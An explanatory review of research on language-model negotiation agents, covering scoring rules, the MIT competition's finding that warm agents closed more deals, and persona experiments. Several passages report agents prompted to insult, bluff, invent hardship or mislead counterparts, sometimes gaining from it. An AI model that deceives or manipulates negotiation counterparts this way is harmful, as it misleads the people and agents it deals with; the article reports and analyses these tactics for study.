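# Empirical payoffs of accommodating versus hard-line language-model negotiators

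## How language-model negotiators are tested and scored

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Since about 2023, researchers have been setting language models to bargain with each other. Each model acts as an agent for a principal, the person or organisation that keeps whatever the agent wins and loses whatever it gives away. The agent on the other side is its counterpart. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release from the business school MIT Sloan.

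Anyone who deploys a language-model negotiator has to decide whether to make it friendly and quick to concede, or cold and slow to concede. The choice could affect how many deals it closes and how much each deal is worth. To measure any effect, researchers need a rule for scoring each conversation and a test case in which they know all the numbers.

### The used chair

MIT researchers used a case about as simple as a negotiation can be in a large competition between AI agents. A seller wants to get rid of a chair that cost $200 and is still in excellent condition. A furniture store will buy it back for $40, and the buyer has seen a similar chair in a local shop for $120.

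The $40 and the $120 come from the two sides' outside options, meaning what each side gets without a deal. (Negotiation scholars call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) The seller shouldn't take less than $40, and the buyer shouldn't pay more than $120. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away. The $80 gap is the surplus, the total gain from a deal over both outside options. The two agents negotiate over how to divide the surplus, and the part each side gets is the value it claims.

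| Outcome | Seller claims | Buyer claims | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $80 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Deal at $110 | $70 | $10 | $80 |
| Deal at $125 | $85 | −$5 | $80 |
| Impasse (no deal) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If they don't reach a deal, the seller still gets $40 from the store and the buyer still gets a chair for $120. Both score zero because neither has gained anything from the conversation.

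The last column stays at $80 whatever the price. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, express this as a formula. If the buyer values an item at *v*, the seller's cost is *c* and they trade at price *p*, the total gains are (*v* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*) = *v* − *c*, because the price cancels out. Total gains can therefore show whether the agents traded when they should have, but not which agent did better. Deng and colleagues measure that by how far the price lies from the midpoint between *c* and *v*, as a fraction of the total gains. The midpoint for the chair is $80, so a price of $110 is 30/80, or 0.375, in the seller's favour.

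A buyer who agrees to $125 has made a mistake, because the shop charges $5 less. Agents can make this kind of mistake, so a scoring rule has to account for it. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online business, gives such a deal a negative score, which lowers the buyer's average.

### From prompt to score

Before the talks begin, each agent receives written instructions, called a prompt. Deng and colleagues use the prompt to give the agent its role, goal and private limit. They instruct it never to cross that limit and to explain its strategy before each message, and they list the few kinds of message it may send. They repeat the instruction about the limit because agents in early trials tended to treat their minimum price as a target. For the chair, the seller's prompt would include the $40 limit and the buyer's the $120 limit, and neither agent would see the other's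 figure.

The style instruction goes into the same prompt and can be short. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, added a line telling an agent that it was "cunning and sly". An instruction to negotiate in a given character is called a persona prompt. Other designers write several pages, with advice on how to open, when to concede and what to say if the other side gets angry. If two sellers have the same model, the same chair and the same $40 but different personas, a persistent gap in their results against the same buyers is evidence of the persona's effect.

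Then the agents take turns. The seller's model writes private reasoning followed by a message, such as an offer of $115. The software removes the reasoning and passes the message to the buyer's model, which replies in the same way. This continues until one agent accepts, one walks away or the turns run out. Bianchi and colleagues allow ten turns in their price negotiation. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that draws on negotiation exercises from MBA courses, allows up to six rounds. The software calculates the scores from the final terms, so nobody has to judge how well an agent argued. A seller who settles at $110 gets 110 − 40 = 70.

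A single negotiation is weak evidence, since the same two models can negotiate differently each time. The buyer or the first speaker may also have an advantage. Researchers therefore run many negotiations and swap the roles. Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 for each ordered pair of models in each of their scenarios. In a round robin, every agent negotiates with every other, so no agent looks good merely because it drew weak opponents.

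When the counterpart in a test is another language model, nobody knows exactly why it gave way or held out. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace it with a simulator that follows fixed rules. They know its price limit, its urgency to reach a deal and how it responds to offers, while the agent under test has to work these out. This makes it much easier to trace a poor result to the agent, but the test is somewhat less realistic because an agent in real use will often face another language model.

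### When there is more than one issue

The chair negotiation is distributive because price is the only issue, so each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Many real contracts cover several issues, which the two sides may value differently. Such bargaining is integrative because both sides can gain by trading concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

Suppose an employer and a job candidate are negotiating how much the candidate works from home and when the job starts. Working from home full time is worth 100 points to the candidate, and having the candidate in the office full time is worth 30 to the employer. An immediate start is worth 100 to the employer, and the latest possible start is worth 30 to the candidate. A halfway position on either issue earns each side half its points for that issue, and both sides get zero if they don't agree on a contract.

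If the candidate and the employer meet in the middle on both issues, each gets 50 + 15 = 65 points, for a total of 130. If they swap concessions instead, so that the candidate works from home full time and starts immediately, each gets 100 points, for a total of 200. The combined total is called the value created.

One principal can do poorly even when the pair's total is high, or well when it is low. Suppose the candidate holds out for full-time home working and also gets a start date halfway between the two sides' preferred dates. The candidate now scores 115 points, more than under the swap, and the employer scores 50, so the value created falls from 200 to 165. An agent can be good at claiming value but mediocre at creating it, so tests with several issues need to report the two separately.

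Zhu and colleagues first subtract each side's outside option from its payoff and call what remains the pie. They then record the pie's size as a fraction of the largest pie the case allows, along with each side's share. In the job example, the outside options are zero and the largest pie is 200 points. The halfway compromise gets 65 per cent of that, split evenly. The candidate's tougher deal gets 82.5 per cent, of which the candidate has about 70 per cent. Splitting every difference is accommodating, but here it creates less value than the tougher deal and earns the candidate fewer points.

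### Averages, and what they leave out

The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement, measured across many negotiations. It matters because a negotiating style can improve the deals an agent makes while causing it to lose others.

Two imaginary sellers each meet 100 buyers for the chair. The easygoing one closes 90 deals at an average price of $75, while the firm one closes 60 at an average of $90. Which did better for its principal?

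If you look only at finished deals, the firm seller did, with $50 of surplus per deal against $35. Researchers call this a result conditional on a deal. But the firm seller also had 40 conversations that came to nothing. Over all 100 negotiations it averaged 0.6 × $50 = $30, and the easygoing seller averaged 0.9 × $35 = $31.50. The ranking has reversed, and neither calculation contains an error. The general relation is an accounting identity, true of any agent in any test:

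*expected payoff = deal rate × payoff given a deal + (1 − deal rate) × payoff at an impasse*

Zhang and colleagues state the formula with the last term set to zero, which is its value when payoffs are counted as surplus over the outside option. In cash, the last term is the chance of no deal times the $40 the store pays for a returned chair. The firm seller then averages 0.6 × $90 + 0.4 × $40 = $70, and the easygoing one 0.9 × $75 + 0.1 × $40 = $71.50. The gap is still $1.50, but if the store paid enough for returned chairs, the firm seller would come out ahead even with the same deals at the same prices.

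A negotiating style can raise one term of this sum and lower another, so a claim that one style earns more is incomplete unless the reader knows whether the average includes failed negotiations and what payoff they were assigned.

The conditional figure can also mislead because the 60 buyers who settled with the firm seller aren't a random sample of the 100. They may well be the ones who were most willing to pay or least inclined to leave, while the easygoing seller's average includes 30 more deals, some of them perhaps with more difficult buyers. Conditional results are useful for seeing how an agent divides the surplus once a deal is in reach, but they are a bad guide to the payoff a principal should expect from using the agent. This measure is called "conditional surplus efficiency" in TERMS-Bench, "surplus share" in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*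 (2026), and "bargained ratio" in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

Win rates are even easier to misread. Bianchi and colleagues count a win when one agent ends up with more than the other, and they exclude ties, including games that end without a trade. Under that rule, a chair seller that fails to reach a deal in half its negotiations and sells at $81 in the rest has a 100% win rate. They also report average payoff over all games, which is more informative for a principal.

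A high deal rate isn't always good either. If the local shop sold similar chairs for $35, no price would suit both sides, so the right result would be no deal. Zhang and colleagues include cases like this and score them separately to detect agents that agree to everything.

Subjective value, which none of these scores measure, is the counterpart's reported satisfaction with the outcome, the process and the relationship. When both sides are language models, a model supplies the rating, which makes it weaker evidence than a price. A principal who sells one chair and never sees the buyer again can probably ignore subjective value, but a firm that meets the same supplier every quarter probably can't.

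### What "hard-line" can mean

People use "hard-line" to mean at least three things: a harsh tone, a firm concession path, and the use of threats or deceit. An agent's concession path is its opening offer plus the size and timing of its later moves.

A negotiator's tone, concessions, honesty and use of threats can easily vary independently. A chair seller who sneers at a bid of $60 and then accepts it has a harsh tone but gives away most of the surplus. Another who thanks the buyer for coming, asks $115 and comes down a dollar at a time is pleasant but very firm. A third might be friendly and flexible but invent a rival bidder. Saying "I can take it back to the store" is a threat to leave, but an honest one. "Accommodating" is ambiguous because it can describe a warm tone, generous concessions or both.

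Persona prompts tend to mix tone with bidding strategy. In one example from Bianchi and colleagues, a "cunning and sly" buyer calls the seller's pricing "laughable" and, in the same message, bids 10 for an object worth 60 to it. If that buyer gets a good price, we can't tell from the final score whether the insult or the low bid was responsible.

Some tests measure different parts of a negotiator's behavior separately. Deng and colleagues instruct their agents to be "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational", but the agents may only make an offer, accept, reject or end the conversation, so they can express any aggression only through the numbers they offer and the timing of their moves. *LLM Rationalis?* covers both natural-language bargaining and bargaining with numeric offers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* tracks the opening offer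 and the fraction of the remaining surplus that an agent concedes per round. For example, if a seller asks $120 for a chair and will accept no less than $40, dropping the price to $100 concedes a quarter of the remaining $80. Detecting deceit requires reading the transcript, and Zhu and colleagues use a judge to assess it and report it separately from the payoffs.

The MIT competition classified styles differently, using two scales from social psychology, warmth and dominance. MIT Sloan describes warmth as being friendly, sympathetic and sociable, with empathy for the other side's needs. Dominance is assertiveness and firm advocacy of one's own interests. The scales are independent, so a high score on one doesn't imply a low score on the other. For example, a seller who says "I'd love you to have it, and I can see you'd look after it, but the price is $110" is both warm and dominant, while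 one who says "Fine, take it for $60" is neither.

In the competition, a language model read each agent's instructions and rated them from 0 to 100 on both scales. The ratings therefore describe what a designer asked for, which may differ from how the agent negotiated. The definition of dominance included forceful manners, ambitious opening offers and good use of an outside option, so a high score can reflect a harsh tone, a firm approach to concessions, or both.

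## The case that warmth pays

The claim that friendly agents earn more for their principals rests mainly on the MIT AI Negotiation Competition, the source of the used-chair case. The organisers, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, found in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) that agents with warm instructions closed more deals than agents with cold ones, and so earned more on average. They also found that warm agents tended to get slightly worse terms in the deals they closed.

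### How the competition worked

Entrants each wrote a prompt for an agent that negotiated on their behalf, as a buyer or seller, or a landlord or tenant, in cases they might never have seen. The organisers recruited them through LinkedIn and negotiation courses, and their knowledge of negotiation and computing varied widely. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best.

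Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. The organisers switched to a used table for the preliminary round, so a prompt tuned to the lamp had no special advantage. Entrants then saw how their agents had done and had five days to revise their prompts and test them on the lamp sale again and on a landlord–tenant case. The final round covered a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a used chair.

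Both rounds were round robins in which each pair of agents met twice per case, swapping roles. The 254 agents in the preliminary round produced 254 × 253 = 64,262 negotiations in the table case. The 197 agents in the final produced 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations in each of three cases, for a total of 180,098 across both rounds. Each finalist negotiated 392 times per case, well above the 100 to 200 negotiations per agent that were typically enough to pick the same winner at least 95% of the time in the organisers' simulations.

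Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so no agent could win by having a better model. The organisers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to a low 0.2. They also added a preface to each entrant's prompt, telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. In trial runs, agents followed their prompts much more closely with this preface. It makes the effect of a prompt easier to see, but it may also make style look more important than it would be for an agent that draws on all its training.

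The organisers reminded all agents that they could walk away. A failed price negotiation scored zero, while a failed contract negotiation gave each side 500 points. The organisers judged entries on value claimed, value created, the counterpart's subjective value and speed (the number of turns needed to reach agreement).

In the table case, agents closed between 9% and 96% of their negotiations, and the average value they claimed ranged from $3.46 to $61.29. In the rental case, average scores ranged from 1,378 to 2,460 points. All the agents faced the same opponents, so the wording of their prompts made a large difference, and the organisers wanted to know how much of that difference came from style.

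### How the organisers scored style

The language model that rated the prompts for warmth and dominance was GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, and it scored each prompt once.

As a check, one of the researchers rated a random fifth of the prompts on the same scales. The researcher's ratings agreed well with the model's for a judgement of this kind, at 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the researcher was the only human rater and had helped to design the study, so would naturally share its idea of what warmth is.

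A low warmth score can mean either that the writer asked for a hostile agent or that the writer said nothing about manners. One entry, "Loser", was an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible, and it scored 0 on both scales. In a sample negotiation over the chair, its agent demanded $200 from a buyer who could get a similar one for $120, refused to lower its price and lost the sale. Entries like this make cold agents look bad for reasons unrelated to coldness.

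A few such entries probably don't explain the whole pattern. But nobody assigned the styles at random, and people who took the trouble to make their prompts warm may also have made them better in other ways. The competition therefore gives good evidence that warm agents did better, but weaker evidence that warmth was the reason.

### What a point of warmth was worth

For each outcome, Vaccaro and colleagues fitted a simple equation:

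*outcome = a + b × warmth + c × dominance*

Here *b* is the difference in outcome associated with one extra point of warmth between equally dominant agents, and *c* is the difference associated with one extra point of dominance between equally warm agents. They estimated both once from all negotiations and once from only those that ended in a deal. These are their estimates for what an agent earned, in dollars for the table and chair and in points for the two contracts. "Ns" marks an estimate that is not distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

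| Case | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, given a deal | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, given a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$0.12 | −$0.12 | −$0.02 (ns) | +$0.01 (ns) |
| Chair | +$0.06 | −$0.02 (ns) | +$0.06 | +$0.08 |
| Employment | +2.23 | −0.66 | +0.52 (ns) | +0.56 |
| Rental | +4.52 | −1.79 | −0.33 (ns) | +0.20 (ns) |

Warm agents earned more on average in all four cases when failed negotiations are included. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned less in all four, although the loss in the chair case was too small to distinguish from zero. These results barely changed when the researchers controlled for the counterpart's own scores.

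The sign can flip because of the deal rate. Warm agents closed more deals in every case, and the chance of a fluke is below one in a thousand each time. To see how the pieces fit together, take two imaginary rental agents that both score 50 for dominance. One scores 30 for warmth and the other 90. The published equations predict the following:

| | Warmth 30 | Warmth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Points per deal | 2,797 | 2,690 |
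| Points at an impasse | 500 | 500 |
| Deal rate | 55% | 70% |
| Average over all negotiations | 1,772 | 2,043 |

(The deal rates here come from the other rows, by the accounting identity for expected payoff, and they match what the researchers' separate equation for deals predicts.)

The warm agent gives away 107 points on each deal, or about 4%, but it closes 15 more deals in every hundred negotiations, each worth about 2,200 points more than an impasse. Per negotiation, the extra deals add about 330 points and the softer terms subtract about 60, so the warm agent comes out 271 points ahead.

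How much a warm agent gives up to avoid failed deals varies a lot from case to case. In the employment case, sixty points of warmth reduced the agent's payoff by about 2% of an average deal. In the table case, they reduced it by $7.20 on deals worth about $50 to each side, or roughly a seventh of the agent's share. The warm agent still earned more overall, because cold agents so often failed to reach a deal.

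Dominance had less consistent effects. It raised value claimed in the chair case, whichever way value was counted, and it helped with the terms of employment deals. It had no detectable effect on earnings in the table case, even though that is the same kind of negotiation as the chair case. It also had no detectable effect on the deal rate in any of the four cases.

That last result partly conflicts with a common summary of the competition. Walsh writes that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse, which is right only if "aggressive" means cold. MIT Sloan illustrates how ruthlessness fails with an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that other agents often walked out on, but its prompt scored 0 for warmth as well as 100 for dominance. Across the whole field, cold agents lost more deals, while agents that pushed hard for their own interests lost no more than anyone else.

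### Why warm agents did well on every measure

Warm agents also created more value in the two contract cases. Each point of warmth was associated with 6.76 more points of joint value in the employment case and 10.43 more in the rental case. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no detectable effect on value created, so these results don't support the idea that warm agents find better trades by asking friendly questions and learning what the other side cares about.

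The employment deals were worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together, with a standard deviation of only 87, so nearly all of them were about equally good. Rental deals varied a little more. Warm agents created more value because they reached agreement more often, and there is no sign that they were better at finding trades.

Subjective value follows much the same pattern. The organisers measured it with a standard seven-point questionnaire that language models filled in. Warm agents got higher ratings, but almost all of their advantage comes from closing deals. Counterparts that reached a deal over the chair gave ratings of about 5.7, almost regardless of which agent they faced. The average over all chair negotiations was 4.96, which implies about 3.4 for those that failed.

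Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether a language model's ratings can stand in for a person's feelings. They took 228 sets of ratings that people had given after real negotiations, and had a model read each transcript and answer as that person. The correlation between the model's ratings and the person's was 0.58, so the model's ratings are informative but miss much of what people felt.

Three of the four judging criteria (value claimed, value created and subjective value) therefore go up whenever an agent closes more deals. A warm agent that does well on all three has mostly shown that it can close deals, so these results aren't three separate pieces of evidence for warmth. Closing deals is still a valuable strength, since about three in ten of these negotiations ended without one.

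Jared Curhan, the MIT negotiation scholar who worked on the competition, told Walsh that warmth kept counterparts engaged. This could explain why a language model would walk out on a rude counterpart even when a deal would benefit it. Curhan also expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with bad treatment. Both ideas are plausible, but the competition didn't test the second because the organisers never varied how badly either side needed a deal.

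### How big the effect is

A gap of 60 points on the warmth scale is large, about the difference between a prompt that barely mentions manners and one that stresses them. In the rental case, that gap is worth 271 points, compared with a standard deviation between agents of 208, so it could lift an average agent well into the top fifth of the field. In the employment case, it is worth 134 points, compared with a standard deviation of 93. The gains were smaller relative to the standard deviation in the chair negotiation ($3.60, compared with $4.59) and the table negotiation ($7.20, compared with $8.19).

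The effect looks tiny when measured as a share of the variation in earnings. Warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of that variation between individual negotiations, so knowing an agent's scores on both would barely help you predict how its next negotiation will turn out.

Both descriptions are correct. The result of a single negotiation depends heavily on who the opponent is and on whether the conversation ends in a deal, so even perfect knowledge of one agent wouldn't help much in predicting it. In the rental case, all differences between agents together account for only about 3.5% of the variation in single results (208 squared, divided by the square of their standard deviation, 1,111). If style explains a little under 1% of that variation, it accounts for roughly a quarter of the differences between agents. The same calculation gives about a quarter for the employment case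 and about a tenth for the table and the chair.

Warmth and dominance explained a quarter of the difference between agents in this competition, which is enough to matter to someone who runs thousands of supplier negotiations. Even so, other factors explained most of why some prompts did better than others.

### Two versions of the same finding

According to the abstract of the paper's first version, which covered about 120,000 negotiations, warm agents reached more deals but claimed less value once a deal was certain, while dominant agents claimed more. In the abstract of the later version, which covered all 180,098 negotiations, warmth was instead associated with better outcomes on all the key measures. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2026, and MIT Sloan announced it by saying that warm agents "consistently outperformed" cold and ruthless ones.

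The data didn't change much between the versions, and warm agents still get worse terms in three out of four cases in the later regressions. The later abstract, though, describes a different average. That choice is defensible, because failed negotiations affect a principal as well as successful ones. But a reader who sees only the later abstract could easily conclude, wrongly, that a warm agent gets better prices.

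The gain in the chair case is also less certain than the headline suggests. The first version estimated it at $0.049 per point of warmth, with a standard error of $0.034, too uncertain to rule out zero. The later estimate of $0.06 is barely statistically significant. The results for the two contracts are much more certain.

### What warm agents wrote

The researchers also used software to count thanks, questions, positive words and similar features in the transcripts. Compared with an agent 60 points colder, a warm agent expressed thanks about 0.18 more times per message and asked about 0.24 more questions. Its messages were about three words longer and a little more positive. Dominant agents expressed thanks less often, and a 60-point difference in dominance was associated with two or three extra turns of conversation.

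The prompts changed how agents talked much more than what they earned. Style explains about 8% of the variation in thanks and 6% of the variation in questions. These shares are modest, but many times larger than the share of variation in earnings that style explains.

According to the later abstract, expressions of thanks, questions and positive wording were associated with deals and higher scores, while long conversations were associated with impasses. This doesn't show that saying thank you more often would help. In the sample transcripts, agents tend to thank each other as they accept an offer, so a deal itself adds to the count. Long conversations may not cause impasses either. Two agents that are far apart on price will keep talking until one gives up, and in that case the disagreement causes both the length and the impasse.

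Some of the language findings also depend on the counting method. In the first version, dominant agents asked more direct questions and hedged less, using fewer phrases like "I think" or "maybe". In the later analysis, which used its own word lists, dominant agents hedged slightly more, and there was no link between dominance and questions. The link between warmth and expressions of thanks appears in both.

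### The winner

The overall winner was an agent called NegoMate, whose prompt dealt mostly with preparation. Before negotiating, it had to write an analysis of its role, rank its objectives and say how each might affect the talks. It then had to summarise its strategy under headings such as opening stance, key arguments, concession plan and bottom line. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The prompt also told NegoMate never to name a price first and to look for solutions that suit both sides.

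Vaccaro and colleagues print one of NegoMate's negotiations, in which it sells the chair to a buyer who opens at $80. NegoMate's notes set a floor of $100, although its real alternative was to sell to the store for $40. It asked for $120, came down to $110 and settled at $100, which gave it $60 of the $80 surplus. Deng and colleagues had found that agents tend to treat their minimum price as a target. Writing down a floor well above the real minimum may be a simple way to prevent that.

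NegoMate came first in points earned, second in subjective value and third in value created. According to the first version of the paper, it reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, compared with averages of 63% to 69% across the final's three cases. It was one of the few agents that got good terms and left their counterparts content. One agent that tricked its counterparts into revealing their limits came second in value claimed but near the bottom in subjective value.

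NegoMate's success is better evidence for preparation than for warmth, because its instructions focus on analysis, with little about kindness. Even the evidence for preparation is incomplete, since the organisers didn't also enter the same prompt without the written reasoning. A similar prompt might add less today, because many newer models reason at length by default, while GPT-4o-mini does so only when asked.

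### The comparison with Axelrod's tournament

The organisers modelled their competition on one that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. A player gains in the short run by exploiting a cooperative partner, but both do badly if both try it. The programs that scored well were nearly all "nice", meaning they never exploited the other player first. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that warmth had the same role in their competition, and Michelle Vaccaro also draws this parallel in MIT Sloan's press release.

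The parallel with Axelrod is loose. He used "nice" to describe how a program moved, regardless of tone, and a nice program gave up the chance to exploit its partner. Warmth in the MIT competition is a property of a prompt, and a prompt can include instructions for both sympathy and very high opening offers, as the one for the agent "Therapist 2.0" did.

The reasons for success also differ. Niceness worked in Axelrod's game because the same two players met many times, so a program that exploited its partner risked retaliation in later rounds. The most famous entry, tit for tat, was nice but struck back at once when exploited. Each negotiation between the MIT agents was a single encounter, and a cold agent lost out because its counterpart left before either had gained anything.

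Still, both tournaments show that making an agent ruthless, as some designers will do to win, can easily backfire against a varied field of opponents.

### Evidence from outside the competition

Few other competitions can confirm or correct these results. In March 2025 the Program on Negotiation, a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, held a summit where Curhan presented the first findings, with Axelrod as discussant. The same panel covered two other contests. In Google DeepMind's Melting Pot contest, AI agents have to get along with unfamiliar partners in simulated social situations. The Human Agent League, part of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, ran from 2017 to 2021 and tested agents that negotiate with people. The descriptions of these two contests include no comparison of warm agents with tough ones.

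Vaccaro presented a more relevant experiment at the summit, in which people negotiated with chatbots. The researchers assigned each chatbot's personality, which avoids the problem that warm prompts may simply be better prompts. Chatbots told to be warm left people more satisfied but got worse results for their own side, while those told to be dominant did the opposite. Only a chatbot told to be both warm and dominant beat an uninstructed one on both measures.

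If those results hold up, warmth on its own costs the principal money when the counterpart is a person. The competition's results could still be consistent with this if most of the people in the experiment would have made a deal anyway, because a warm agent would then lose money on softer terms while rescuing few negotiations that would have failed. The Program on Negotiation's summary doesn't include deal rates, so this explanation is only a guess. Vaccaro also described the results as preliminary and planned to repeat the experiment with larger samples.

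## The case that hard bargaining pays

Warm agents did better in the MIT competition by closing more deals, and dominance clearly raised overall earnings only in the chair case. In some experiments by other researchers, tougher agents earned more, and in the two strongest of these they closed about as many deals as the other agents.

"Tougher" means something different in nearly every experiment. There is quite good evidence that negotiators do better when they ask for a lot and concede slowly. The evidence that insults, anger and threats help is poor, and some findings suggest they make results worse.

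### Coaching from an AI critic

The oldest of these experiments, from *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), had one model sell a balloon to another. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer always replied with $10. After each game, a third model, the critic, read the conversation and gave one player three suggestions for getting a better price. That player then played again with the old conversation and the advice in its prompt. Its opponent was always GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with no record of earlier games.

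The critic gave standard bargaining advice, telling players to anchor on a high price, act surprised at an offer, pause before replying or be ready to walk away, but also to build rapport and split small differences. In one game printed in the paper, the coached seller offers $17 as a special price for a buyer it trusts, then turns down $15, claiming it wouldn't cover its costs. The tone is friendly, so this experiment tests the effect of conceding less readily, with some bluffing, but does not test harsh manners.

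One round of advice raised sellers' average prices over 500 games:

| Seller | Before advice | After the critic's advice | After human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

The human advice, three tips picked at random from a list of ten, worked about as well. Buyers were harder to coach. Advice saved GPT-4 about $3.00 and Claude 1.3 about $1.20, but it saved weaker models 50 cents or less.

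All these prices come from negotiations that ended in a deal. Fu and colleagues tracked the deal rate in a longer experiment, where players got new advice over five rounds. As sellers raised their prices, they lost more deals. Buyers who got better prices also ran a greater risk of ending up without a deal, though GPT-4 managed this trade-off better than the other models.

Whether the coached sellers earned more overall depends on what an unsold balloon is worth, and the researchers don't give it a value. If it is worth $10, the critic's advice raised Claude 1.3's surplus from $5.40 to $6.98 per deal, so the seller earns more overall unless it loses more than about 23% of the deals it used to make. If an unsold balloon is worth nothing, losing 10% of those deals would erase the gain.

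The deal rates are also a little uncertain, because a language model classified whether each conversation had ended in a deal, and it was worse at spotting failures than successes.

### Insults and begging

Bianchi and colleagues tested harsh manners more directly. Their platform, NegotiationArena, has three games:

- In the selling game, an object costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer.
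- In the ultimatum game, the first player has $100 and the two must agree how to split it within eight turns, or both get nothing.
- In the exchange game, one player has 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other has the reverse, and each tries to increase its total.

The researchers first compared four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1) without personas. They used only GPT-4 for the style tests, in which the first player never had a persona. The second player had either no persona, a "cunning" one or a "desperate" one, and each pairing played each game 80 times.

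The cunning prompt told the agent to be sly and added, "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them." It sets a hard-line tone and invites deception. It produced the most striking result in the ultimatum game, where a second player without a persona almost never got more than half the money. The cunning player got more than its opponent in 82% of the games that had a winner.

But that win rate leaves out ties, including games in which both players got nothing. When Bianchi and colleagues averaged the money over all games, the cunning player earned about $49, almost exactly as much as the player without a persona. In one game they print, the insults brought in $65. If that was a typical success, roughly a quarter of the games ended with nothing, and the principal took more risk for the same average earnings.

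In the selling game, by contrast, the buyer had little left to gain. Even without a persona, GPT-4 as buyer paid an average of only 41 across the seller models, for an object that cost the seller 40. Bianchi and colleagues write that both personas raised average payoffs in all three games, but their ultimatum result shows that an increase can be too small to matter.

The desperate persona, which told the agent to fake desperation and beg, did better. In their abstract, Bianchi and colleagues report that it raised payoffs by 20% against standard GPT-4, but they don't say there which game or games the figure comes from.

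If feigned desperation pays, this result is evidence for deceit in a fairly warm tone, not for tough negotiation, although people sometimes cite it that way. The agent invents a hardship to get a concession, which is manipulative but not aggressive. In one sample message, the begging buyer offers 45 and promises to be "forever grateful", whereas the insulting buyer in the same game opened with a bid of 10.

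#### Why a high opening offer can work

A further experiment on the same platform better supports the case for hard bargaining, although it involved no tough persona. In 100 selling games between copies of GPT-4, the final price rose with the seller's first offer (rank correlation 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together). Bianchi and colleagues also found that both sides tended to propose a price close to the average of the last two offers.

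An agent that does this is easy to exploit. If both sides follow the rule exactly, the price settles at

*final price = (first offer + 2 × first reply) / 3*

Suppose a seller opens at $120 for a used chair, the buyer replies with $60, and each later offer is midway between the previous two. The next offers are $90, $75 and $82.50, and the price approaches $80. If the seller opens at $150 and the buyer still replies with $60, the price approaches $90. The seller gains one dollar for every three it adds to its opening offer, without being rude. The buyer can also gain by replying with a lower offer, saving two dollars for every three it cuts.

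Real agents follow the rule only roughly, and a buyer may answer a higher opening with a lower bid. The correlation of 0.72 probably also overstates the effect, because the seller's cost varied from 20 to 40 between games, and a seller with a higher cost has reason to both open and settle higher.

### Seven personas in the same game

The best evidence that telling a model to be tough can improve its results comes from *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (November 2025), in which Jeon, Suh and colleagues gave personas to both players in NegotiationArena's selling game. They ran 1,737 negotiations, about 250 for each persona in each role, using six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

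In the MIT competition, people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones. In this study, the researchers wrote all the prompts and assigned the personas themselves, which largely removes that problem.

Three of the seven personas are hard-line in some sense. The competitive one pressures the other side and may open with an extreme offer, the cunning one misleads, and the selfish one refuses to concede without a good reason. The cooperative persona readily accommodates the other side, and the altruistic one will sacrifice its own gains. The desperate persona exaggerates its need, and the control has no assigned personality.

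The table converts average prices into surplus, out of a possible 20. A seller's surplus is the price minus 40, and a buyer's is 60 minus the price.

| Persona | Surplus as seller | Draws as seller | Surplus as buyer | Draws as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 16.0 | 4% | 13.6 | 4% |
| Cunning | 15.1 | 5% | 13.0 | 2% |
| Selfish | 11.6 | 5% | 11.0 | 4% |
| Desperate | 7.5 | 5% | 13.3 | 3% |
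| Control | 7.5 | 9% | 9.0 | 8% |
| Cooperative | 3.9 | 3% | 7.6 | 9% |
| Altruistic | 3.6 | 8% | 7.7 | 9% |

A competitive seller earned about four times as much as a cooperative one. The gap between buyers was smaller but still large.

In Jeon and colleagues' study, every persona closed at least 91% of its negotiations in either role, and the competitive one closed at least 96%. These are minimums because the study doesn't report an exact deal rate, and its "draws" include both impasses and deals at exactly 50. The published averages add up only if each draw counts as a sale at 50, which would credit both sides with 10 points for a failed negotiation. Even if every draw was an impasse worth nothing, the competitive seller's average would fall only from 16.0 to 15.6 and the cooperative seller's from 3.9 to 3.6.

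These deal rates help explain why the result differs so much from the MIT one. About three in ten negotiations failed in the MIT final, so an agent could save many deals by keeping its counterpart negotiating. Here no more than 5.5% failed, so warmth could save very few deals and results depended almost entirely on price.

The results also qualify the finding on feigned desperation. In the original selling game, the agent that begged was the buyer. Here, begging helped buyers about as much as being competitive did, but desperate sellers earned no more than the control, so the results give a principal no reason to use this tactic when selling.

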